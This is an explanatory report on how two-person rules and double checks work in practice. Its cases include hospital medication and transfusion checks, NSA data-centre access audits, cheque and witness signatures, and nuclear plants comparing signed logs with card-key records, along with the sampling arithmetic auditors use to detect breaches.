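Both staff members did all the identity steps independently in 21 per cent of transfusions, and all the steps for the blood itself, such as checking its type and expiry date, in 31 per cent. The requirement to ask patients to spell their names lowers the first figure. Of the 73 health services that clarified their policies on spelling, only 29 required staff to ask for it, so many staff who fell short of the national guideline were probably following their employer's policy. All 82 health services that sent in their policies required two people, but only 58 required them to check independently.

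The middle column also combines cases in which the second person did nothing with cases in which the pair did the step together, so readers cannot tell from it how often the second person was effectively missing.

British auditors got a higher figure. In the National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *National Comparative Audit of Bedside Transfusion Practice 2024 (Re-audit)* (2024), they observed 2,918 transfusions at 166 sites. Only about two-thirds of sites required two people, and some let an electronic device replace the second. Of the 1,764 two-person checks that the auditors classified, staff did 931 independently and 833 (47.2 per cent) together. Many staff misunderstood what an independent check was.

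Much of the gap between the rates of independent checking in Britain (53 per cent) and Australia (21 per cent) comes from the way auditors counted. The British auditors classified each check as a whole, while the Australian figure required independence at every step. On most individual steps, the Australian rate was between 38 and 51 per cent. Both rates are probably too high, because the British auditors asked staff to say aloud what they were checking and could prompt them if they missed something, and the Australian auditors were told to step in if staff failed to check independently.

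The British audit found one advantage in having two people check separately, which was that at least one of them was more likely to cover every step. It also points to a risk in replacing people with machines, because staff who used an electronic device were less likely to complete each kind of manual check, including those the device could not do, such as asking patients their names and inspecting the bag for leaks.

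### Why nurses check together or skip the check

Finding a colleague can take longer than the check itself. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a children's intensive care unit in Michigan where the computer locked after a nurse scanned certain drugs and stayed locked until a second nurse signed. The team found that nurses took 7.5 minutes on average to find someone, with times ranging from 2 to 32 minutes. The lock required a second signature but gave both nurses a reason to hurry, since one was waiting to use her computer and the other had left her own patients.

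Nurses elsewhere give similar explanations. In a survey of 48 British children's nurses summarised by Zhao and colleagues, 85 per cent said interruptions were a barrier to double-checking, 83 per cent blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65 per cent said a second nurse was sometimes unavailable. Observations of nurses at work partly support these explanations. Nurses in Sydney had 50 per cent higher odds of completing a required double check at weekends, when wards are usually quieter, and the British children's hospital also had higher double-checking rates at weekends.

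Deference is harder to observe. In interviews, junior nurses said they were reluctant to challenge senior colleagues and sometimes struggled to find a second checker they felt able to approach. New nurses also checked less when they saw senior nurses skip the check. A senior nurse and a nervous junior may therefore satisfy the rule with little chance that the junior would object to anything.

Some nurses skip or rush checks because they think the checks are pointless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes primed checks as "performative at best" and as a way to produce the two signatures the hospital required. One nurse saw no need to recheck an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She would usually be correct, which makes the habit hard to break. Nurses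 in other studies were more willing to double-check when the drug was dangerous, the calculation was difficult or the patient was very young.

Some staff do not know what the rule means. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) analysed policies from 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run National Health Service hospitals. Of these policies, 63 per cent required independent checks, but only 26 per cent explained how to do one or why independence mattered. They also asked the trusts' medication safety officers how closely practice followed policy. Only 4 per cent of the 48 who replied chose "always", and the most common answer was "some of the time". *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* covered 16 English trusts. At one of them, the second signature was meant to confirm that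 the right patient was getting the right drug at the right pump settings, but nurses there thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe.

Clearer instructions would probably help, but nurses at the Sydney hospital independently checked 1 per cent of doses, even though its instructions were already clear. Westbrook's team acknowledged that some nurses may not have read them. Still, reading the flow chart seems unlikely to have led many more nurses to check separately, since many people have reported that they lack the time.

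### The dispute over mandatory double checks

Westbrook argues that hospitals should let nurses decide when to ask for a second check. She relies on the Sydney study, her later simulation trial and the Michigan unit, which stopped requiring double checks for most high-risk drugs.

Konwinski's team came to that decision after at least four projects in five years had tried to improve compliance without any appreciable change in error rates. An error in the unit in 2019 prompted another review, and this time the team asked whether the check was worth having. In the year after the change, the error rate for the drugs concerned fell from 1.21 to 0.78 per cent. The team's fuller analysis, published in 2024, covered 37,968 doses and 4,417 patients over 40 months. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) reports that, in this analysis, double checks did not reduce medication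 error rates, length of stay or mortality. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check.

This is useful evidence that one unit could drop the rule without visible harm, but the team compared periods before and after the change, so anything else that changed in the unit could have affected the results. The error counts came from staff reports, and staff report only a fraction of the errors they make. Without the second nurse, there is also no witness who might have reported the first nurse's mistake, so reported errors could stay level or fall even if actual errors rose. Death and length of stay do not depend on reporting, but so many other things affect them in intensive care that a moderate rise in drug errors might not show.

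The unit also kept its double checks for chemotherapy and for feeding through a vein, and left heart patients out of the pilot. Its nurses were already scanning barcodes, and Patient Safety Solutions suspects that scanners and automatic dose calculations had taken over much of the second nurse's work. The same commentary describes an error that a scanner cannot catch. A doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the computer confirmed that the nurse had the right drug, dose and patient, because the order itself was wrong. The nurse had second thoughts after giving the injection and treated the patient.

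The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals on drug errors, argues in *Independent Double Checks* that independent checks are worth the effort if hospitals reserve them for a few tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. ISMP opposes requiring them for every high-risk drug or for all children. It recommends barcode scanning to confirm the drug, dose and patient, and a second person at the bedside to catch problems such as wrongly programmed pumps and mixed-up lines. It also accepts that a confusing label may mislead both people.

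ISMP cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95 per cent of errors. At that rate, it calculates, a process with errors in one case in ten would end up with errors in one in 200. But the 95 per cent figures come from studies of pharmacists' dispensing work, and a pharmacist at a counter has fewer distractions than a nurse on a ward. Konwinski and colleagues, who read the ISMP paper while reviewing their own rule, objected that none of the studies it cited took place on a nursing unit. In a study of double checks during anaesthesia, the rate was 58 per cent. In a simulation, checks by a second nurse caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's details. What the second person has to look at may therefore matter as much as having a second person.

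Both sides think that hospitals require too many double checks and want nurses to be able to ask for help, but they disagree about whether any compulsory checks by people should remain. Westbrook provides strong evidence that routine compulsory checks, as nurses actually do them, use a lot of resources and bring little measurable benefit. Her evidence on whether independent checks prevent errors on wards is weak, because her team saw so few of them. ISMP's evidence suggests that a good independent check can catch most errors, but it doesn't show that busy nurses will do one.

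ISMP's position therefore depends on whether staff would check independently if they had to do so only occasionally and for obviously dangerous acts. Transfusions are the closest real example. In Britain, roughly half of two-person transfusion checks were independent with an auditor watching, which is far better than 1 per cent but well short of what the rule requires.

An English study due to run from September 2026 to April 2028 should provide better evidence (ISRCTN, 2026). It will help six services at three hospital trusts to reduce routine double-checking. Researchers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change and count the errors themselves, which avoids the main weakness of the Michigan results. The study has no randomised comparison group and is meant to prepare for a randomised trial.

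### What observers miss

Westbrook's team expected the observers' presence to raise compliance and reduce errors, although it hoped that months on the wards had lessened the effect. The 93.5 per cent rate of completed checks is therefore probably higher than on ordinary days, while the true share of independent checks could hardly be much lower than the 1 per cent observed. The Sydney observers worked only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the Australian transfusion auditors excluded emergencies with severe bleeding. Both choices were sensible, but they left out some of the times when a second person is hardest to find.

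These studies also set out to measure mistakes, not theft, and a nurse who meant to steal would be unlikely to do so in front of a researcher. Yet one purpose of double checks on controlled drugs such as opioids, which all 82 trusts in the study by Halligan and colleagues required, is to stop staff from taking the drugs. A primed check may be adequate for that purpose, since a nurse who has already been told the dose can still see where the drug goes. She does need to stay until the patient has received it, so the fall from 97 to 80 per cent between the medication room and the bedside is more relevant to theft than the 1 per cent in Sydney.

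## Audits and inspections of signatures and access

The observers on hospital wards watched people check, or fail to check, as they worked. Auditors usually arrive months later and rely on written records, interviews and checks on whether locks are shut. They can cover a whole year, including the nights and emergencies that the ward studies left out, and can enter places that would not admit an academic observer, such as intelligence agencies.

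An auditor first reads the two-person rule to learn which acts it covers and what the second person has to do. This can reveal failures in the rule itself. Some Australian health services, for example, did not require independent checks before transfusions, so their staff could follow the employer's rule and still miss the national standard. The auditor then samples records, such as door log entries or paid cheques, and looks for two names on each. Interviews follow, and they can reveal that staff understand the rule differently from the people who wrote it, as when English nurses thought the second signature covered only the contents of a syringe. Finally, the auditor tests the control itself, for example by trying to open a cabinet that should be locked.

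Audit interviews work only if people feel free to talk. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 describes a former supervisor at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, who threatened to deny subordinates promotion if they reported security violations. An auditor interviewing that team could easily have been told that there were no problems.

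### What a sample can rule out

Auditors rarely check every record, so their conclusions depend on how many they sample. If 1 per cent of the entries in a log breach the rule, a random sample of 25 has about a 78 per cent chance (0.99²⁵) of containing no breaches, so it finds one only about 22 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, the auditor needs to sample 299 entries, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

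If an auditor draws n records and finds no breach, the highest breach rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Records sampled | Chance of finding a breach if 5% of records breach | If 1% breach | If 0.1% breach | Upper bound if the sample is clean (3/n) |
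|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 22% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% | 5% |
| 299 | over 99% | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 2,995 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 0.1% |

The sample size should depend on how serious a failure would be. An auditor who can tolerate failures in 5 per cent of cases needs only about 60 clean records, which may be reasonable for travel claims but is a poor standard for a server room. If people break a two-person rule 5 per cent of the time, an insider who waits through 100 occasions has a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one lapse. Even at a 1 per cent rate, the chance is better than even. A clean sample of 299 records, which most organisations would consider thorough, is still consistent with a lapse rate of just under 1 per cent.

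With one breach in the sample, the upper limit on the true breach rate is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n when there are none, so one breach in 299 records is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per cent. An auditor who dismisses one missing signature as an isolated slip ignores evidence about that rate.

These figures assume a random sample from a large set of records. A smaller set needs a smaller sample, because each clean record leaves fewer that could contain a breach. If a log has 300 entries and three breach the rule, a random sample of 189 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. That is most of the log, so the auditor may as well check every entry.

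Convenient samples are much worse at finding breaches. Suppose all of a year's breaches fell in one week, when half the team was ill. An auditor who pulls the complete log for a single week has about a 2 per cent chance of picking that week, however many entries it contains. Drawing the same number of entries at random from the whole year would give a far better chance of finding a breach.

The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach he sees. He can recognise a blank signature line, but a false entry with two names looks the same as a true one. If 1 per cent of entries are false and he spots one in ten of those he draws, for example because the second person was on holiday that day, he detects a breach in only 0.1 per cent of the records he draws. He then needs about 3,000 records instead of 299 for the same chance of finding at least one breach.

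Auditors cannot find unrecorded breaches by sampling records. Suppose people enter a room 1,000 times in a year. On 990 occasions two people enter and sign the log, and on the other ten one person enters alone and signs nothing. An auditor who reads all 990 log entries will find no breach and calculate an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the breach rate. That bound is correct for the logged visits, but the breach rate for all visits is 1 per cent.

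To find events missing from a log, an auditor has to start from something other than the log. A bank statement shows every cheque that cleared, including any the firm left out of its register, and a count of the drugs in a cupboard shows what has gone, whether or not anyone signed for it. For rooms, auditors usually compare the signed log with the door's own records, and they can also inspect the room.

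### The National Security Agency's data centres

The best-documented attempt to impose a two-person rule and then audit it took place at the NSA. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. In June 2013, after the leaks became public, the agency began Secure-the-Net, a programme of 40 initiatives. One required two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, which house the agency's servers and stored data. General Keith Alexander, then the director, introduced the requirement, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

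The director wanted all 40 initiatives finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the Senate and House intelligence committees that it had completed 34. In a classified annex to the intelligence authorisation act for 2016, Congress then required the Defense Department's inspector general to assess whether the agency had fixed the weaknesses behind the breach and completed the programme. The government later declassified the inspector general's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), with heavy redactions.

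From January to July 2016, the auditors examined seven of the 40 initiatives, choosing those they thought mattered most for network security and insider threats. They chose four sites: the agency's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University where the agency is a tenant. To test two-person access, they read the agency's policies and each site's written procedures, interviewed data centre managers and other staff, and reviewed logs. They also tried to get into server cabinets.

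The auditors concluded that the agency had only partly implemented two-person access. Staff had followed consistent processes for authorising people to enter the data centres, but controls inside were weaker. The auditors saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at the Texas, Utah and North Carolina sites. They also found that the agency had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment in the rooms. The text around this passage is redacted, so the absence of headquarters from the list is only weak evidence that its racks were locked.

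It makes sense that the rule worked better at the door than inside. Authorising entry produces a form that a manager can file and an inspector can read, but once two people are inside, one of them has to keep watching the other. Locked racks protect against lapses in that watch. The 2016 findings show that three of the four sites lacked this safeguard, but not that anyone was alone with an open rack or misused one.

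A document review would not have found the open racks, because the procedures could have required locks and the managers could have believed that staff used them. The racks were open even while auditors were in the building, when people normally take more care, so they were probably open at least as often on other days.

### What "complete" meant

The DoD Office of Inspector General also found that the agency had reported some initiatives as complete after only partial progress. The office's published text describes two-person access as ongoing and does not make clear whether it was one of the 34 initiatives that Congress had been told were finished.

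One initiative aimed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, meaning more control over a system than ordinary work requires. The agency recorded it as complete in July 2013. Auditors repeatedly asked for the numbers before and after, but officials could not provide them. They had tracked privileged users on a manually kept spreadsheet and no longer had it. The agency had withdrawn access from some users and made them reapply, which gave it a reliable count for the first time. It reported this count as a reduction, and the number of privileged users then rose.

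Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the people whom the agency allows to move data on removable media such as USB drives. The list of agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency asked everyone who needed the role to apply for it. Officials decided that the number of applications was lower than an earlier estimate, which they admitted they could not support, and marked the initiative complete in March. The number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months, and each new agent added to the insider risk that Sagan described.

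The auditors traced these problems to the lack of a plan. The agency started without defining what would count as finished, and officials sometimes wrote the internal report on an initiative after declaring it complete. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks.

The agency disputed the tone and asked the auditors to replace that remark with wording about urgency. It argued that a June 2015 deadline had not been feasible and called its progress since 2013 "a good news story". The auditors accepted that the agency had been reacting to a crisis but kept their text. An agency that has just lost 1.5 million documents should act before it has a perfect plan, but acting fast in 2013 doesn't excuse giving Congress an inflated account in 2015.

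In the public version of the report, the auditors advise the agency to set milestones for extending two-stage authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and automated monitoring to all system and network administrators. They also advise it to use consistent processes for granting privileged access and data transfer authority, and to regularly reconcile its counts of the people who hold them. Most of the wording of the three formal recommendations is redacted, and the legible text recommends nothing specific about racks, keys or two-person access. The agency agreed with all three, FCW's *Watchdog* reported, but the auditors thought it had answered some only in part and asked for more detail. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the agency did what the auditors wanted in its server rooms.

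### The same finding, year after year

The NSA's inspector general inspects the agency's sites and reports to Congress every six months. Until 2018 all these reports were classified. The first public version, covering October 2017 to March 2018, listed problems with two-person access among the significant problems from earlier audits that the agency had still not fixed. According to Nextgov, the agency had 699 open recommendations at the time, and 76 per cent were overdue.

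The finding reappeared a year later in the report for October 2018 to March 2019, along with the same complaints about security plans and virus scans, according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls* (2019). Three consecutive inspector general reports, for October 2020 to March 2021, April to September 2021, and October 2021 to March 2022, then repeated in identical words that two-person access controls "are not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms". The last of these covered a period ending almost nine years after Snowden's leaks.

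The finding is hard to interpret because its wording is identical in each period. Inspectors may have found new failures at new sites each time, or the office may have carried forward one old recommendation that nobody had closed. The wording could refer to rooms without a second lock, people working alone, or open racks, and it doesn't include the number of rooms inspected or the number that failed. The only indication of scale is a general statement that inspection teams "find many instances of noncompliance" with rules protecting networks and data.

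The pandemic made the later findings weaker still. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2020 to March 2021 explains that inspectors could not travel, so they conducted four new inspections virtually, by reviewing documents and interviewing people remotely, and sent four overseas sites advice based on documents they had already collected. The inspector general acknowledged that visits in person "yield results that virtual inspections may not". A virtual inspection could miss an unlocked rack, for example. When a virtual inspection finds no problem with a two-person rule, inspectors have therefore checked mainly the rule's paperwork.

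In the same report, Inspector General Robert Storch stopped tracking the target completion dates that the agency had set for itself. His office now counts every recommendation as outstanding from the day it is issued until the agency has dealt with it. Storch expected this to make the agency act faster and thought it better reflected his independence. As a side effect, the public can no longer see how many recommendations are overdue, which it could in 2018.

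The reports do give totals by age. The figures in the table come from those two reports and from the *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2021 to March 2022.

| End of period | All open recommendations | From inspections | From inspections, open for about five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 542 | 308 | 6 |
| September 2021 | 764 | 471 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 677 | 409 | 11 |

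The totals are weak evidence about two-person access. The finding is among the inspection recommendations, but it could be one of the 11 oldest or have been split among dozens of newer ones at different sites. A rising total may also reflect more inspections. The office made 469 recommendations in the middle period, far more than in the period before or after, and the agency closed 252 in the same six months. Even a falling total would not show outsiders that the agency had fixed the two-person access problem.

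In 2011 the inspector general also found that parts of the agency and its contractors could buy computer equipment and software without the required approvals, and recommended automatic controls. By March 2022 the agency had them for software but was still developing a process for hardware. Hardware may take longer because a system can refuse a software purchase that lacks an approval, but a physical item can enter a building by many routes. Two-person access to rooms is more like hardware in this respect, since each site has its own doors, racks, keys and staff.

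A two-person rule can fail simply because there are too few staff to follow it. The inspector general found weaknesses in the agency's Rules-Based Targeting, which is part of how it directs its collection of communications (ClearanceJobs, 2022). One was that the agency had too few people to carry out the required two-person validation. Nurses gave the same explanation for missed double checks. Auditors can test this explanation more easily than most by comparing the duty roster with the number of checks required.

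### Two signatures on a cheque

Auditors have better evidence when they examine payments, because a bank keeps its own record of each cheque it pays. An auditor can draw a sample from the bank's list and check the image of each cheque for a second signature. A firm cannot hide a payment from this check by leaving it out of its own register.

The image of a cheque can show two signatures even if the second signatory never reviewed the payment. If a treasurer signs blank cheques before going on holiday, each one later carries two genuine signatures, but the treasurer has approved payments without knowing the amount or the payee. A signature stamp creates a similar problem because the image doesn't show who used the stamp. Auditors therefore look for blank cheques that are already signed, ask who keeps the stamp, and compare cheque dates with the days the signatory was away.

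Banks may pay a cheque that bears only one of two required signatures, though many organisations assume that their bank will reject it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on which American states base their cheque laws, an organisation's signature is unauthorised if one of two required signatures is missing. But banks process cheques by machine, and the Code does not require a bank to examine each one by eye if its own procedures don't call for it and are in line with general banking practice. Many banks also state in their account agreements that they do not enforce two-signature requirements and regard them as the customer's internal affair.

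The Code also expects customers to read their statements promptly. A customer who does not report an unauthorised signature within a year of receiving the statement can no longer claim the money back from the bank, even if the bank was careless. In practice, the organisation therefore has to enforce the second signature itself. If the person who writes the cheques also reconciles the bank statement, nobody else may notice a missing signature.

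Suppose a small town's auditor checks a random sample of 60 cheques and finds three with only one signature. The failure rate in the sample is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 per cent. If the town issued 2,000 cheques that year, probably between 20 and 280 had only one signature. The estimate is enough to show the council that it has a problem, but far too imprecise to show a year later that the problem has shrunk, unless the second sample is much larger.

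The right response to missing signatures also depends on which cheques lack them. Three small payments to the electricity company, signed in a hurry, call for a reminder, while three payments to the clerk who wrote the cheques call for an investigation. For this reason, auditors often choose large or unusual payments to check. This makes them more likely to find fraud, but the failure rate among the chosen cheques no longer estimates the rate for all cheques.

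Invoice approvals raise the same question of whether the second person looked. The *Semiannual Report* to March 2022 includes an audit of pandemic payments to NSA contractors. The NSA Office of the Inspector General questioned more than $16.4 million, or 40 per cent of the charges in its sample, and blamed insufficient invoice reviews, reduced staff and "an over-reliance on contractor-provided information", among other things. An approver who checks an invoice only against what the contractor supplied is making a primed check, because the invoice and its supporting documents come from the same source and will usually agree even when both are wrong.

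### Witness signatures

Witness signatures cover acts that destroy or change an item, so nobody can repeat the check later. When an American pharmacy or hospital destroys controlled drugs from its stock, federal rules require two employees to witness it and sign the record. Hospitals commonly ask for a witness when a nurse discards the unused part of a dose, and police forces may ask for one when officers weigh and seal seized drugs.

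An auditor can count blank witness lines quickly and with little room for dispute, but the count can mislead in both directions because a colleague may watch without signing or sign without watching. For example, a hospital unit might discard leftover opioids 400 times in a year. A colleague might watch and sign in 340 cases, watch but forget to sign in 8, sign without having watched in 48, and do neither in the remaining 4.

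An auditor who reads every record finds 12 missing signatures, a rate of 3 per cent. In fact 52 disposals, or 13 per cent, were unwitnessed, and only four of them are among the 12 with missing signatures. The other eight were witnessed but not signed for. If managers discipline staff for blank lines, staff will fill them in, and next year's audit will show an improvement even if no more disposals are witnessed.

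Auditors can also use other records to check whether the witness was on shift and whether the same two people sign for each other unusually often. They can check that the amount taken from the cupboard equals the amount given to patients plus the amount discarded. This will catch a nurse who records too little waste, but not one who makes the amounts balance by recording false waste and having a witness sign for it, which is what the witness rule is meant to prevent.

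A physical recount is stronger evidence when the items still exist. Seized drugs stay in storage until a court has finished with them, so an auditor can reweigh a sealed bag and compare the result with the weight that two officers signed for. A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but not when. A match is good evidence that the contents were intact, though it can't prove that both officers were present for the original weighing. If the drugs were poured down a sink, the auditor can only check the signatures and whether the recorded amounts add up.

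### Why audit findings are not compliance rates

The Defense Department's auditors saw unlocked racks at three of the four sites they visited. That 75 per cent rate can't be applied to all NSA sites, because the auditors did not choose the sites at random, and four would be too few even if they had. Three failures in a random sample of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The seven initiatives were not typical either, since the auditors picked those they considered riskiest. Inspectors generally go where they expect trouble, which is sensible on a limited budget but makes their findings a poor guide to the average.

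Announced inspections can also make a site look more compliant than it usually is. The NSA's inspectors gather documents before planned inspections, which gives a site time to complete its paperwork and remind staff of the rules. Surprise visits avoid some of this, and the inspector general's list of work for April to September 2021 includes one short-notice inspection. Failures found during an announced inspection are still informative, because the site had time to prepare.

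Auditors count exceptions, and an exception often means that evidence is missing. In the year to March 2022, for example, NSA managers decided what to do about roughly $687 million of spending that the inspector general had questioned in financial audits, mostly because supporting documents were lacking. They disallowed $2,500. The managers belonged to the agency under audit, so their leniency doesn't prove that the money was well spent. But the $687 million isn't a measure of improper payments, and a blank witness line doesn't always mean that nobody witnessed the act.

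The *Semiannual Report* to March 2021 repeats the finding on two-person access, but it also names identity and access management as the strongest of the eight areas in the agency's annual computer security evaluation, for the third year running. All eight areas needed improvement, so the ranking is only relative. The two results are also compatible, because an agency can be good at deciding who should have an account and bad at making sure that two people enter a server room together.

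Auditors are also a second check and can fail in the same ways. An accounting firm gave a clean opinion on the accounts of an NSA staff welfare fund, but the agency's inspector general found a material misstatement that both the firm and the agency's managers had missed. Inspectors general from other agencies review the NSA inspector general's audits, and in 2021 they judged the office's quality control sound and made three minor criticisms.

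Redaction affects both positive and negative findings. Classified versions may contain the number of rooms, the sites and the reasons, so members of the congressional committees may know far more than the public about how well the NSA follows its rule. The public has a few general sentences and no denominator for calculating a failure rate. It can be confident that inspectors repeatedly found the control inadequate between 2016 and 2022, but it cannot tell whether staff broke the rule once a year or every day.

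## Machine records compared with what people signed

Auditors look for unrecorded exceptions by comparing a signed log with a machine record of the same events, a check called reconciliation. They match the events that both records should contain, then investigate any that appear in only one record or differ between the two.

In an invented example, a company requires two people in its server room and asks them to sign a paper log, while a card reader on the door records every badge. In one month the log contains 200 visits, each with two names, and the door record contains 212. The auditor matches a signed visit to a door visit if they start within ten minutes of each other.

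| | Two badges at the door | One badge at the door | No door record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names in the log | 184 | 13 | 3 |
| Nothing in the log | 9 | 6 | unknown |

The log alone gives a compliance rate of 100 per cent. The door record alone gives 91 per cent, because 193 of its 212 visits have two badges. The auditor then looks into the 19 visits with one badge, 13 of which were signed in the log. Camera footage shows that in eight of those 13, the second person followed the first through the open door without using a badge. In the other five, the second signatory was somewhere else. Four of the six unsigned visits were emergencies that staff had entered in a separate break-glass register, and nobody can explain the other two.

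One person was therefore alone in at least 11 of the 215 known visits, or about 5 per cent. Seven of the 11 were unrecorded exceptions. In the nine unsigned visits with two badges, people followed the rule but did not sign. The three signed visits with no door record took place while the reader was broken, so the signatures are the auditor's only evidence for them.

The "unknown" cell covers visits missing from both records. If the two records missed visits independently, the auditor could estimate how many there were. The door recorded 197 signed visits and 15 unsigned ones. Applying that ratio to the three signed visits that the door missed gives 3 × 15 ÷ 197, or about 0.2 of a visit. But somebody who wanted to hide a visit would try to stay out of both records, so the true number could be much higher.

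The number of mismatches also depends on the ten-minute window. If the door clock is fifteen minutes slow, every visit becomes a mismatch. If the auditor allows two hours, a lone visit at noon can match a signed visit at 1 p.m. An auditor should therefore fix the window before seeing the results and report how the count changes with a wider or narrower one.

### Signed rounds at nuclear plants

In the early 1990s, American nuclear plants compared machine records with signed logs on a large scale. Their operators walk round the plant on each shift, inspect equipment and sign a log. These rounds need only one signature, but a witness under a two-person rule also signs to confirm that they were in a particular place and checked something.

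On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's card-key records. The operator had marked areas "SAT" (satisfactory) without entering them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the case in its *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992). Seabrook's owner set up a team that reviewed logs dating back to the plant's full-power licence and found more discrepancies. Some broke the plant's technical specifications, the binding operating limits in its licence, and some involved licensed operators.

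Other plants also checked their own records. Millstone found that several operators had not completed rounds they had signed for, and extended the check to everyone in that job. Oyster Creek was already comparing door records with rounds at random, and found false entries. Random checks at Haddam Neck had found nothing by April 1992, but the NRC did not say how many were done, so there may have been too few to show much. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost their job, several resigned and others were suspended.

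The NRC next asked its inspectors to assess every plant's logs and published the results in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993). About 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between the security computer's records and the signed logs. Operators, radiation technicians and contractors on fire watch had all made false or incomplete records.

This figure shows that the problem was widespread, but it does not measure how common false entries were. A site with one bad entry counts the same as a site with hundreds. The chance of finding at least one depends on how many entries the plant checked. The NRC warned against comparing plants, because some had card readers on more doors than others and some had greatly enlarged their samples after finding a first discrepancy.

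The plants also learnt why the entries were wrong. Some operators thought a signature meant only that somebody, possibly a colleague, had done the round. Where a shift required more than one round, operators generally did the first rigorously and the second much less so. At one plant, managers found that nobody could reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing. An honest operator there would have had to report unfinished rounds every shift, so the schedule encouraged false entries. Nurses who cannot find a colleague to check a dose have a similar problem.

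The NRC sent a formal notice to every plant with logging violations but imposed no fines, because the plants had found the violations themselves or through audits that followed its 1992 warning, and had disciplined the staff. This was lenient, but it preserved the plants' incentive to check their records, since fines for each mismatch would have favoured plants that checked the fewest entries.

### Recent cases at nuclear plants

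Workers continued to falsify records in later cases. According to a 2016 NRC order, seven people at the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana deliberately skipped hourly fire inspections and falsified the logs, and a supervisor deliberately failed to correct the problem. The NRC's list of enforcement actions against individuals includes a senior radiation technician at the Hatch plant in Georgia who submitted surveys of areas he had not entered, using data copied from earlier surveys. The NRC cited the technician and, according to *2024 Reactor Actions*, the plant's operator. Radiation levels in a room often change little, so a reviewer who saw only the survey forms might never have noticed the copying, but a door record could show that nobody had gone in.

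AP's *Nuke commission says radiation worker falsified records* (2017) reports an NRC account of the closed Vermont Yankee plant that bears more directly on the value of a second person. For about eight months in 2016, a senior technician did not test night-shift workers for radiation exposure and falsified the records. The workers did get their tests when a second technician was on duty. The second technician may have deterred the first or may simply have done the tests. The workers were safer with two people on shift in either case, but the two explanations have different implications for a two-person rule.

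More signatures do not always help. At Turkey Point in Florida, three mechanics falsified information in a work order for a safety-related valve in January 2019, according to a 2021 NRC press release. That July, technicians at the same plant started work on the wrong pump after they "did not follow the proper verification steps", according to an NRC inspection report. The NRC concluded that two of the technicians had deliberately given inaccurate information, and proposed a $150,000 fine for the two incidents together. If colleagues agree on a false account, their signatures will match, so a manager needs evidence that none of them produced, such as a record from the pump itself.

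Investigations of suspected false statements are a poor measure of how often this happens. The NRC's investigators opened 65 such cases in the six years to September 2025, between six and 18 a year, according to its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. These cases cover only suspicions that reached an investigator, and some were unfounded. At the Columbia plant in Washington state, for example, someone alleged that a technician had changed a radiation survey to avoid locking an area, but investigators found that the change was a proper correction.

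In another case, investigators looked into claims that trainee reactor operators had signed for watches they had not completed. They reported "widespread misunderstanding of the applicable regulatory requirements" but did not find deliberate falsification. The NRC had found much the same confusion over signatures in 1993. An auditor who finds a false entry should therefore ask what the signatory thought the signature meant before deciding it was deliberate.

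### Purchases and payments

Companies' accounting software keeps a single event log of purchases, adding a line whenever somebody creates an order, approves it, records a delivery or pays an invoice. Each line has the order number, the action, the time and the user's account. Process mining uses these lines to reconstruct the path each purchase followed.

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2013) argued in *The case for process mining in auditing* that process mining lets auditors examine every transaction instead of a sample. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, they described the method's most important feature as the system's automatic recording of extra data about each transaction, independently of the person being audited. A clerk who approves an order does not enter the name or date, so the clerk cannot backdate the approval by writing a different date.

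An auditor can use the log to test a two-person rule in four ways:

- Find payments with no approval.
- Find payments where one account both created and approved the order.
- Find approvals that came after the payment.
- Find orders that somebody changed after the approval.

The last test catches breaches that a count of names would miss. Suppose a clerk creates an order for $8,000 and a manager approves it. The clerk then corrects it to $18,000, and the company pays that amount. The log contains two accounts in the right order, but only the clerk approved the $18,000.

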